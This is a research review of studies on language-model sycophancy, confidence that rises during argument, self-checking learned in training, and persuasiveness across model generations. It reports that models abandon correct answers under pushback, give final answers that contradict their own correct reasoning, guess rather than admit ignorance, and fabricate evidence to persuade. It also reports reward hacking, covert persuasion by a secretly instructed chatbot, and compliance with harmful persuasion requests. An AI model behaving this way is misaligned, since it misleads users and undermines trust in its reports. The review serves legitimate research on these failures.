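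Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of small open models at successive stages of training to find where caving comes from. After each answer, they replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Models that had only been pretrained largely kept their answers. Every post-trained version abandoned correct answers more often than the pretrained model it came from, even among answers given with equal confidence. When the objection named an alternative answer, most post-trained models gave up high-confidence answers as often as low-confidence ones. That fails the Bayesian test, because the same objection should overturn high-confidence answers less often.

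The versions that had only learned to imitate examples already caved, so training on preferences can't be the only cause. Yao and colleagues also found that pretrained models defer to claims placed in the question itself, and give a professor's claim more weight than one from an unreliable source. The studies they review disagree about when in training caving begins. One found that it grows mainly during preference training, and another found that small pretrained models already abandon their answers about half the time.

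More recent models differ widely in how often they concede. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) uses problems from statics, the study of forces on structures at rest. It gives a model a student's correct solution and the student's claim that the solution is wrong. Commercial models rejected the correct solution 12.4% of the time on problems they had solved themselves. The rate was 25.5% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1.6% for Gemini 4 Argon. The models varied more in their ability to resist the student than in their ability to solve the problems.

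*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a different test, in which asking "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of answers and a false counter-claim changed 15–34%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 switched from a right judgement to a wrong one in 18% of trials. Models clearly don't always give in, but the 1.6% figure comes from one kind of problem and one kind of objection.

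### Confidence that rises during an argument

Models that give way to users can also become more confident while arguing. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 policy debates among ten models. After each of three speeches, each model privately bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning. Because only one side can win, the bets should average 50 in every round. They averaged 72.9 after the opening speeches and 83.3 at the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished at 75 or higher.

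A model might have good reason to expect to beat a weaker opponent, so models also debated copies of themselves. Their average confidence still rose from 64.1 to 75.2. When models were told that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their bets started at 50 but rose to 57.1. Asking models to consider why the opponent might win reduced the rise to about 3 points.

These bets measure a model's confidence that it will win, not its belief in the position it was told to defend. A model in the role of a debater may also imitate a debater's confidence. College debaters in an earlier study put their own chances of winning at 65% on average, so people show some of the same bias. Private bets gave no reason to bluff the opponent, and the results were almost the same when the bets were public.

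In *CRAwDAD* (2025), pairs of models debated questions about cause and effect. Models that successfully defended an answer were no less confident afterwards, and those that switched often became more confident in the new answer than they had been in the old. Models were more likely to switch when their opponent was more confident. The instructions told them to be confident, which makes their high initial confidence unsurprising but doesn't explain why it kept rising.

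Confidence can also harden without an opponent. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested six models on forecasting questions, contested opinions and decisions about whether to accept academic papers. A second model read their step-by-step reasoning and estimated how strongly they believed a claim at each point. The researchers then calculated how well the starting belief predicted the change that followed, using the slope of a regression line:

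change in belief = slope × starting belief + constant + error

The martingale property implies a slope of zero. A positive slope means that beliefs move further in the direction they already leaned, which He and colleagues call entrenchment. They found a positive slope in 51 of 54 set-ups that used step-by-step reasoning. The average slope was 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for contested opinions. With a slope of 0.1, a belief that starts at 80% rises 4 percentage points more per step of reasoning than one that starts at 40%.

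The further the slope was from zero, the less accurate the forecasts tended to be, but He et al. could not show the same link for decisions about papers. Random errors in estimating the starting belief would push the slope below zero, so they can't explain a positive one. But a positive slope could reflect a change in wording more than in belief, since a model that has effectively settled on an answer may open with a tentative sentence and close with a firm one. He et al. did not systematically study models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, though they included one, DeepSeek R1, and its slopes were positive too.

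### Stubborn and pliable at once

Models can become surer when they argue and still give in when someone objects. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports both behaviours in one experiment, in which a model answered a question, received advice, and then answered again. When the model could see its first answer, it tended to stick to it and became more confident. When its first answer was hidden and the advice contradicted it, the model changed its mind in up to 85% of cases, giving the advice more weight than it deserved.

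*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) put reasoning models under pressure over eight turns of conversation. In the most common failure among the strong reasoners, the written reasoning remained correct and reached the right option, but the final answer in the same reply changed to a wrong one. This is closer to compliance than to a change of belief, because the pressure changed what the model told the user but not what it had worked out.

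The same reward, human approval, could teach a model both to sound sure and to back down when challenged. Raters mark down hedged answers, so a model gets more approval by sounding sure when the reader hasn't taken a side. People also tend to prefer agreement, so when a user objects, the model gets more approval by yielding.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Nobody rated the debaters whose confidence rose, and the instruction to win may be enough to explain their behaviour. The models that learned only from examples still caved, possibly because those examples show assistants apologising whenever a user corrects them. To test the role of approval, researchers could train one copy of a model on ratings from neutral readers and another on ratings from users who had objected, then compare how the copies behave in each setting. None of the experiments described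 here made this comparison.

### Persuasion-balanced training

Training a model only to resist objections would be a poor remedy for caving, because the model would also resist valid corrections. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) therefore trained models to resist mistaken objections and accept valid corrections. They had two small models discuss trivia questions and built a tree of conversations by generating several possible replies at each turn.

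Each reply earned a point if its answer was right, plus the points earned by the replies that followed from it. For example, a right answer followed by three replies scoring 1, 0 and 1 received 3. The researchers paired replies to the same message, marked the higher-scoring one as preferred, and kept equal numbers of cases where the model should hold firm and where it should give way. They then trained the model on these pairs with DPO.

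For comparison, they trained other versions only to accept corrections or only to resist them. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 70B. In the misinformation test, an adversary argues for a false answer over several rounds. The last two columns come from conversations in which half the challenges were right and half were wrong.

| Version | Adopted misinformation | Accuracy before → after "Are you sure?" | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
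|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.8% | 73.1% → 40.1% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Trained to accept | 85.8% | 65.2% → 55.7% | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Trained to resist | 15.1% | 43.9% → 43.5% | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Balanced | 22.7% | 73.2% → 73.4% | 80.4% | 68.7% |

The version trained to resist was the best at rejecting misinformation, but it corrected only 14% of its wrong answers, and in some training runs it learned to refuse to answer at all. The balanced version was better than the original at both resisting misinformation and correcting its wrong answers. When the original 70-billion-parameter model discussed questions with a weaker 8-billion-parameter one, the team's accuracy depended heavily on which model spoke first. Balanced training largely removed this effect and raised the team's average accuracy from 71.7% to 74.2%.

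Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then examined what made a balanced 8-billion-parameter model change its answer. They could predict its decisions with 96% accuracy from the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the rival one. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference. This meets part of the standard for good updating, because the model ignored tone and gave up weakly held answers more readily. But its decisions depended mainly on how probable it already rated each answer, so a sound argument may still fail to correct a model that is confidently wrong.

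This is still preference training, but a program chose the preferred replies by counting right answers, so a reply gained nothing from a convincing error. This required questions with known answers.

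## Checking an answer before giving it

A model can also raise objections to its own answer before the user sees it. It has to do this in new text, because it produces one token at a time and can't edit earlier ones. If the third line of a calculation is wrong, the model has to correct it in a later line.

A model can check an answer by working it out again with a slower method. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 all ten times it was asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons at length before answering, went through the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. A model can also test an answer by looking up a source, running a program, or looking for a counterexample, for instance by putting zero into a formula it has just derived. When a check fails, the model can backtrack,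 dropping its approach and starting again from an earlier point.

### When checking pays

Suppose a model's first answers are right 60% of the time, and checking raises this to 80%. With a verifiable reward of 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one, checking raises the average reward from 0.60 to 0.80. The reward depends only on the result, so the wording of the check doesn't affect it and nobody has to read the check.

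With a preference reward, the gain depends on what the rater can see:

gain in approval = gain in accuracy × (approval of right answers − approval of wrong answers) + effect of the visible check

If checking corrects 20% of a model's answers, half of its errors, and raters approve 80% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones, the corrections raise approval by 0.20 × 0.15, or 3 percentage points. Checking can also change how an answer reads, which may raise or lower approval, because raters tend to mark down doubts but may reward signs of checking, even empty ones. If the check leaves a stated doubt in the answer and this lowers approval by 5 points, approval falls by 2 points overall, even though the answers are more accurate. Rewarding approval and rewarding correctness favour the same behaviour only if raters catch errors and ignore signs of doubt or checking.

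A developer can prevent visible checking from influencing the judge by hiding the reasoning. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *DeepSeek-R1* when they trained R1 to be helpful. Their reward model scored only the final summary, so a check in the reasoning could earn reward only by changing the summary.

A verifiable reward doesn't make checking free, because checks use up tokens. A model that reaches its length limit before answering usually earns nothing.

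### The evidence from DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Guo and colleagues also trained a version called R1-Zero, using reinforcement learning on a model fresh from pretraining. For each question in mathematics, programming or logic, the model wrote 16 solutions. A program scored the final answers and the format, and the training algorithm, GRPO, compared each score with the others in the group:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

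If the reward depends only on correctness and 4 of the 16 solutions are correct, each correct solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes all the tokens of the correct solutions more likely, including any sentence that rechecks a step, even though the reward doesn't measure checking.

On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Ten words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "verify" and "mistake", became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was nearly absent early on and rose sharply after step 8,000. In one solution the model wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here."

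The word count is weaker evidence than it looks because the list includes "but" and "however", which often have nothing to do with checking, and because the solutions were also getting longer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 mathematics problems to R1-Zero and to the pretrained model it came from. The average length of correct answers was eight times greater after the training, rising from 621 characters to 4,965. If the two measurements are comparable, reflective words increased no faster than the text as a whole. Length alone can't explain the late spike in "wait", but R1-Zero's developers doubled the maximum length of a solution at about the same time, at step 8,200, which gave the model more room to reconsider.

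Some of the extra length may not have helped. Liu and colleagues point out that GRPO divides each solution's adjustment by its length. Each token in a wrong 4,000-token solution therefore receives a quarter of the penalty given to each token in a wrong 1,000-token solution, so training favours long wrong solutions over short ones. With a corrected algorithm, wrong solutions stopped growing steadily longer.

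### What the model has to start with

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) asked why the same training helps some models much more than others. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, started with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of identical reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%.

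Before training, Qwen already verified results and backtracked much more often than Llama. To test whether this caused the difference, the researchers first trained Llama on worked examples that showed these behaviours, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama then did as well as Qwen. Examples filled with placeholder text left it at about 30–35%, so extra length alone was not enough. Examples with the right behaviours but wrong answers worked as well as correct ones.

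When the examples contained four behaviours, reinforcement learning increased verification and backtracking but reduced the other two, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. This fits the covariance result from the theory of RLHF, which holds for any reward and implies that optimisation can't amplify a behaviour the starting policy never shows.

The results also suggest that pretrained models already check their answers, which is an objection to the claim that reinforcement learning *teaches* them to. Liu and colleagues found self-reflection in the pretrained model behind R1-Zero, including the line "Wait, I'm overthinking." *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) reports that models get better at pointing out their own errors as pretraining goes on. The behaviour can still be rare. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found it in about 0.6% of a pretrained model's answers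 to mathematics problems, a far lower rate than in models trained on the output of reasoning models.

Answers that include reflection aren't always more accurate. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 answers from R1-Zero to each of a set of questions on which it sometimes reflected. On nearly half of the questions, the answers with reflection were no more accurate than those without. Reflection may still have helped, since a model might reflect mainly when an attempt is going badly.

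### Where "wait" comes from

The most detailed study of the objection, *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, October 2026), tracked the word "wait" through the training of open models. It examined 18 cases of reinforcement learning on pretrained models that hardly ever used the word. Accuracy on a standard set of mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the 18 cases the models still hardly ever used the word. Other openers, such as "hmm" and "hold on", did not take its place.

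| Model and training | Accuracy, before → after | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B: reinforcement learning, word absent at the start | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B: imitation of R1's reasoning | 35.8% → 89.5% | under 0.01 → 3.25 |
| OLMo-3 7B: late pretraining on selected data | 0.1% → 35.7% | 0.04 → 4.03 |
| OLMo-3 7B: reinforcement learning, word present at the start | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |
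| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B: reinforcement learning after examples full of "Wait" | 41.0% → 77.6% | 7.52 → 0 |

Models mostly pick up the word from examples of reasoning in their training data. Reinforcement learning may then multiply it, as in OLMo-3, or remove it, as in the last row, where accuracy nearly doubled while the word disappeared. (The first row exaggerates the gain in accuracy, because the prompt format suited the pretrained model badly.)

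A model can check its answers without putting the checks into words. Late in its Countdown training, Gandhi's Qwen model stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another until it found the solution. It was still checking, but counting such remarks would not have detected it.

Kou and colleagues also tested whether "wait" indicates an error. They gave OLMo-3 partial solutions, some correct and some with an arithmetic error inserted, and checked whether it wrote "wait" within the next two sentences. After reinforcement learning, the model did so for 73.7% of the errors, up from 47.1%, but also for 25.4% of the correct versions, up from 19.9%. If 5% of steps contained an error, only about 13% of its uses of "wait" would follow one.

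A model can also learn from examples of reflection without learning to correct itself. *First Try Matters* (2025) reports that training models to imitate solutions with more reflection mainly made their first answer more accurate. The researchers then varied the share of training examples in which reflection corrected a wrong answer, from none to all. These examples helped no more than those in which reflection confirmed a right answer.

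Verifiable rewards therefore create an incentive to check, and they have strengthened checking in some models that already did it. They can also greatly raise accuracy without increasing visible checking. All 18 of Kou's cases involved mathematics and models of up to 32 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models may behave differently.

### Why grading for correctness rewards guessing

Checking sometimes reveals that the model doesn't have an answer. A reward based only on correctness then gives it no reason to admit this, as Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025. Let p be the chance that the model's best guess is right:

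- expected score for guessing = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p
- expected score for "I don't know" = 0

If a wrong answer scores the same as no answer, guessing raises a model's expected score whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday is right about once in 365 times. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still raises the expected score when the search finds nothing.

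The same calculation applies to the tests that developers use to compare models. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a later version of the argument in *Nature*, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They tested a simple check on four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered 4,326 factual questions twice, then compared its two answers and withheld them if they disagreed. Every model gave fewer wrong answers with the check, but the models also withheld some right answers, which lowered their accuracy, so a developer who chose between versions by accuracy would have rejected the check.

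A correctness reward encourages checks that correct a wrong answer, but discourages those that lead a model to admit ignorance instead of guessing. Human raters can be better in this respect, because they may prefer "I don't know" to a mistake they notice.

The habit is hard to remove with instructions. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models that a right answer would earn 1 point and a wrong one would lose up to 100. With a 100-point penalty, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models typically declined to answer less than 1% of the time, yet got more than 10% of answers wrong. Models trained to reason did no better than the others.

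The incentive doesn't determine how every model behaves. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini declines to answer many questions on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. The company's older o4-mini answers nearly all of them and gets slightly more right, but it makes far more errors and is wrong more than three-quarters of the time. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says that GPT-5 still makes up facts, but much less often than earlier models, especially when it reasons. Developers can also change the incentive by penalising wrong answers during training.

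### Questions without an automatic check

Guo and colleagues had no reliable automatic check for tasks such as writing, so for general requests they used a reward model trained on another language model's preferences. They used it only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage, because more steps could lead to reward hacking. In one run, the reward kept rising while the model's performance on competitive programming problems fell.

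Training on checkable questions seems to help with some other questions too. R1-Zero was trained on mathematics, programming and logic, but it scored 75.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built on the same pretrained model, scored 59.1%. The scores don't show whether checking produced the gain, and the two models also differed in the rest of their training.

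Kou's counts suggest that the habit of writing "wait" may not carry over well from mathematics to other subjects. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, OLMo-3 wrote "wait" 17.1 times per 1,000 tokens on school mathematics problems but only 0.22 times on MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. The MMLU-Pro prompt included worked examples, which may have led the model to write in a different style. But another version of OLMo-3, which had first learned from examples of reasoning, used the word 2.34 times per 1,000 tokens with the same prompt. Broader training examples may therefore matter more than the reward for whether the habit carries over.

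Even MMLU-Pro has an answer key, so none of these experiments measured whether a model trained on checkable problems checks its work more carefully when it gives advice or writes an essay.

### Checking for show

A model can write reasoning that looks like checking after it has already settled on an answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for this in DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity partway through the reasoning. They also interrupted the models and made them answer immediately. A separate language model, the monitor, read the reasoning up to the same point and judged whether it had reached an answer.

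On easier questions that mostly require recall, the probe could often predict the final answer near the start of the reasoning, long before the monitor could find it in the text. The researchers measured this mismatch by comparing how quickly the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose as the reasoning went on. A difference near 0 means the written steps and the internal answer developed together. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 on the easier questions and 0.227 on GPQA Diamond.

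Much of the text on easy questions was therefore unnecessary. By stopping the model once the probe was confident enough, Boppana and colleagues could cut up to 80% of the tokens on the easier questions and 30% on GPQA Diamond, with similar accuracy. The extra text isn't necessarily an attempt to impress anyone, since a reward for correct answers neither encourages nor penalises unnecessary steps.

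Backtracking and sudden realisations were more informative. They appeared almost only in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted substantially, which suggests that they reflect real uncertainty. The results were inconsistent on whether they occurred at the same moment as the probe's shifts. A change of direction is thus some evidence that the model was unsure, but a long, orderly derivation on an easy question is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer.

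### Reasoning and persuasion between models

Explicit reasoning affects persuasion as well as accuracy. In *Disagreements in Reasoning*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had language models try to talk one another out of correct answers to multiple-choice questions and out of their positions on contested claims. One experiment varied what the target model received along with the argument.

| Added to the argument | Targets persuaded |
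|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Mismatched reasoning from another model | 32.4% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that logical coherence makes shared reasoning persuasive. But length seems to matter more, since padding alone produced 16 points of the 19.5-percentage-point gain. Content also had some effect, because mismatched reasoning made the argument less persuasive than no reasoning did. When the persuader kept its reasoning private, the effect was small and inconsistent: persuasion fell 7.4% for Gemini and 1.9% for Qwen, but rose 2.1% for Hunyuan.

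Reasoning had a clearer effect on the targets. On the multiple-choice questions, others persuaded a target less often when its reasoning mode was on. The rate fell by 7.8% on average when the persuader's reasoning was hidden, and by 29.7% when it was shown. Asking ordinary models to think step by step helped slightly.

These targets always started with the right answer, so resistance was always the correct response. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a model that found the flaw in the argument from one that had become harder to persuade. The second model would also resist correction when it was wrong. The listeners were all language models, so the result for padding doesn't show that people would find a long display of reasoning equally convincing.

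## Whether each model generation persuades better than the last

Researchers have to test language models on people to find out whether newer models are more persuasive, because models are poor judges of how persuasive an argument is. When Anthropic used models to score arguments in 2024, the scores did not correlate well with human judgements.

Persuasive ability has probably risen with each model generation, though few experiments compare successive models directly. Attempts to persuade people of plainly harmful things became rarer in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during 2025 and more common in Google's. Almost nobody has tracked convincing errors from one generation to the next.

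### From Claude 1 to Claude 3

In *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), Anthropic compared five of its models from three generations. Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words supporting it, and rated it again. The 56 claims covered 28 topics on which few people have firm views, such as ethical rules for space exploration. The study had 3,832 participants, and three people rated each argument.

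Each model generation was more persuasive than the last. Among the small models, Claude 3 Haiku scored higher than Claude Instant 1.2. Among the large ones, scores rose from Claude 1.3 to Claude 2 to Claude 3 Opus. Opus scored about as well as the human writers, who were ordinary participants competing for a bonus. All the arguments were roughly the same length, so length does not explain the later models' higher scores.

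The researchers gave each model four prompts and averaged the results. One prompt asked for logical reasoning. Another, which was the most persuasive overall, allowed the model to make up facts, statistics and "credible" sources. The scores therefore partly measure how well a model fabricates evidence, and a later model that refused to fabricate could have scored lower even if it argued better.

As a control, participants read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and these arguments hardly changed their views. Invented evidence persuaded them on topics where they had little knowledge to check it against.

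### Seven models from 2025

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people and seven newer models. Each participant in the main groups talked with a chatbot about either raising the US federal minimum wage to $15 an hour or letting immigrants without legal status pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. The researchers then compared participants' support for the policy with support in a placebo group, most of whom had watched an unrelated video.

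In the first experiment, in August 2025, the chatbots raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 percentage points on average, and a human campaign video of under a minute raised it by 13.5. An earlier study by several of the same researchers, using an older Claude model, found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive.

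The second experiment, in November 2025, tested newer models from three of the four companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted opinion by 18.7 points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. These averages are imprecise because the effects varied widely by policy and by direction of argument. The 95% confidence interval for Claude is 8.7 to 28.6 points.

The raw figures from the two experiments can't be used to compare successive generations of each model family. In August, the chatbots argued for the tuition policy and against the minimum wage regardless of what the participant already thought, whereas in November they always argued against the participant's own view. A person who already agrees with a chatbot can't be won over, so the same model could get different scores in the two experiments.

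Grok 4 was tested in both experiments, however, so it can serve as a rough baseline. The table shows each model's effect divided by Grok 4's effect in the same experiment, for the two positions that chatbots argued for in both.

| Older model → newer model | For the tuition policy | Against the minimum wage rise |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.19 → 1.64 | 1.25 → 1.59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash → Gemini 3 | 1.11 → 1.32 | 1.11 → 1.31 |
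| GPT-4.1 → GPT-5 | 1.01 → 1.18 | 0.92 → 1.37 |

All six ratios rise, which suggests that the newer models were more persuasive. But a chance dip in Grok 4's November results would raise every ratio, so the six are not independent evidence. Google's entry also changed from a model in its lighter Flash line to one outside it. Chen and colleagues did not design the experiments for this comparison.

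The wording of the instructions can reverse the apparent trend. Half the chatbots were told only to persuade, and the other half were also told to rely on information. With the plain instruction, the effect rose from 17.1 points for GPT-4.1 to 20.4 for GPT-5. With the information instruction, it fell from 12.7 to 11.0. The plain instruction also put GPT-5 ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 17.4. A developer that tested only one prompt could draw the wrong conclusion about both the trend and the ranking.

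Chen and colleagues also had a language model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Participants' opinions moved further when the chatbot urged them to act, for instance by signing a petition. They moved less when it rebutted the participant or acknowledged uncertainty and trade-offs. These correlations may not be causal, since a chatbot may argue back more when someone resists. If the association with uncertainty is causal, admitting doubt reduces both a model's persuasiveness and the approval it receives.

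### Against expert persuaders

By 2026, out-persuading crowd workers was no longer much of a test for leading models. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared several of these models with increasingly skilled people in typed conversations about British policy issues. The strongest group was 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues, were paid £30 an hour to research them for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group shifted opinion on a 100-point scale, compared with a non-political chat.

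| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen crowd workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for coaching and spent about eight hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. The tool showed them which of their conversations had worked and what the AI would have written at any point. Their improvement was not statistically significant. The AI's 4.1-point lead in the last row comes from the experiment with the coached debaters. The lead before coaching, calculated the same way, was 6.0 points.

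The AI lost its lead only when the researchers made it write at human speed and length, and it then tied with the coached debaters. Its replies normally averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. Under these limits, the number of fact-checkable claims the AI made fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the average number of accurate ones accounted for 75%. This fits poorly with Chen and colleagues' finding that conversations with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive. However, the first measure is a count of claims of any kind, compared across groups, and Chen and colleagues' is a rating of how prominent explicit evidence was in individual conversations.

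If volume drives persuasion, a new model could score higher because it writes more. That can't explain the rise from Claude 1 to Claude 3, where the length was fixed. Nor does it explain the November 2025 rankings, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a larger average effect than GPT-5 despite writing a median of 769 words per conversation to GPT-5's 1,096.

The advantage extended to donations in another experiment, where participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a non-political chat, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years raised it by 6.6 pence. The effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, when the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable.

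In 2024, Anthropic's best model was about as persuasive as ordinary writers, and by 2026 leading models were beating champion debaters. These results are hard to compare because the task also changed. Anthropic's participants read one short argument, while those in the later experiments had conversations lasting a median of 14 minutes. The later experiments also pooled old and new models, from ChatGPT-4o to GPT-5.4, so their main results compare AI with people and are little help in comparing model generations.

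### A meta-analysis that found no difference

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons of AI and human persuaders from seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total. On average, the two were equally persuasive. The researchers found no significant difference between the comparisons that used GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3 models (p = 0.596).

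This is weak evidence against a rise in persuasiveness. Their search ended in May 2025, so it covered none of the models that Chen and colleagues tested. With so few comparisons, the confidence interval runs from an advantage of 0.25 standard deviations for GPT-4 over GPT-3 to an advantage of 0.12 for GPT-3 over GPT-4. Each effect is also measured relative to human persuaders, so a model can look worse because it was compared with more persuasive people.

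When Hölbling and colleagues adjusted for topic and format, GPT-3 came out as significantly more persuasive than GPT-4, and Claude 3 as less persuasive. This result deserves little trust because every GPT-3 comparison used a single written message and every Claude 3 comparison used a conversation, so only the four GPT-4 comparisons could help separate the effect of the model from that of the format. The researchers also warn that they may have fitted their equation too closely to too few studies.

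### Persuasive ability in ordinary use

A persuasion experiment guarantees that participants hear the argument, but in everyday use most people ask a chatbot about something else. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot service and paid 3,160 registered voters to use it. After four weeks, they secretly instructed one group's chatbot to argue against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally.

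Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, that was about 1 percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero. People in another group used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks, then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them. That conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

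The service ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, which were both persuasive enough. In a separate survey, one conversation about basic income shifted opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude. But the covert chatbot mentioned the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never came across it, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to give the chatbot more chances to bring up basic income.

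The rarity of the covert arguments does not fully explain the small effect, because even among users who heard at least one argument due to the secret instruction, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard over twice as many arguments as those who gave it the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The sentences that named basic income totalled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Passing remarks seem to persuade much less than a sustained case, so better performance on the standard persuasion test may make little difference to what people come to believe through ordinary use.

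The experiment probably understates what a determined company could do. Velez and colleagues told the chatbot to be discreet, and they changed its instructions but not its training. On the other hand, they chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to move, and they paid people to have at least ten conversations a week.

In a check directly relevant to RLHF, they took 437 messages that had opened covert conversations, generated new replies under the instruction to persuade openly, and scored both sets of replies with a public reward model. The covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher. Users of the covert chatbot were slightly more likely to say that it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. If developers' own reward models score replies similarly, training on approval would discourage open campaigning. It could still reward less obvious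 features, such as a confident tone, that help a wrong answer pass as correct.

### How often models try

Persuasion attempts follow a different pattern, because developers can train a model to refuse. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) repeated their 2025 test on newer models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, a report for the research organisation FAR.AI. In the original test, even the most cautious model tried to persuade in about a quarter of cases on plainly harmful topics, such as terrorist recruitment.

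OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reduced this compliance rate to close to zero. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, up from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On less clear-cut topics, the GPT and Claude models improved much less. They refused to argue for conspiracy theories, or for undermining human control of AI, only 15–20% of the time, though their predecessors had hardly ever refused.

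Google's models show no steady trend in how often they attempt harmful persuasion. Over about a year, the rate rose and fell across successive versions of Gemini Pro. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a smaller model, nearly always attempted it, but Gemini 3 Flash did so much less often than Gemini 3 Pro. The rate also depended on settings. Gemini 3 Pro attempted harmful persuasion about 90% of the time when set to reason briefly and about 25% when set to reason at length. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero at every setting.

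These figures measure whether models follow an instruction to persuade, so they don't show whether a model would try to persuade people without being asked. Still, near-zero rates in two companies' models show that a newer model isn't necessarily more willing to persuade people of harmful things.

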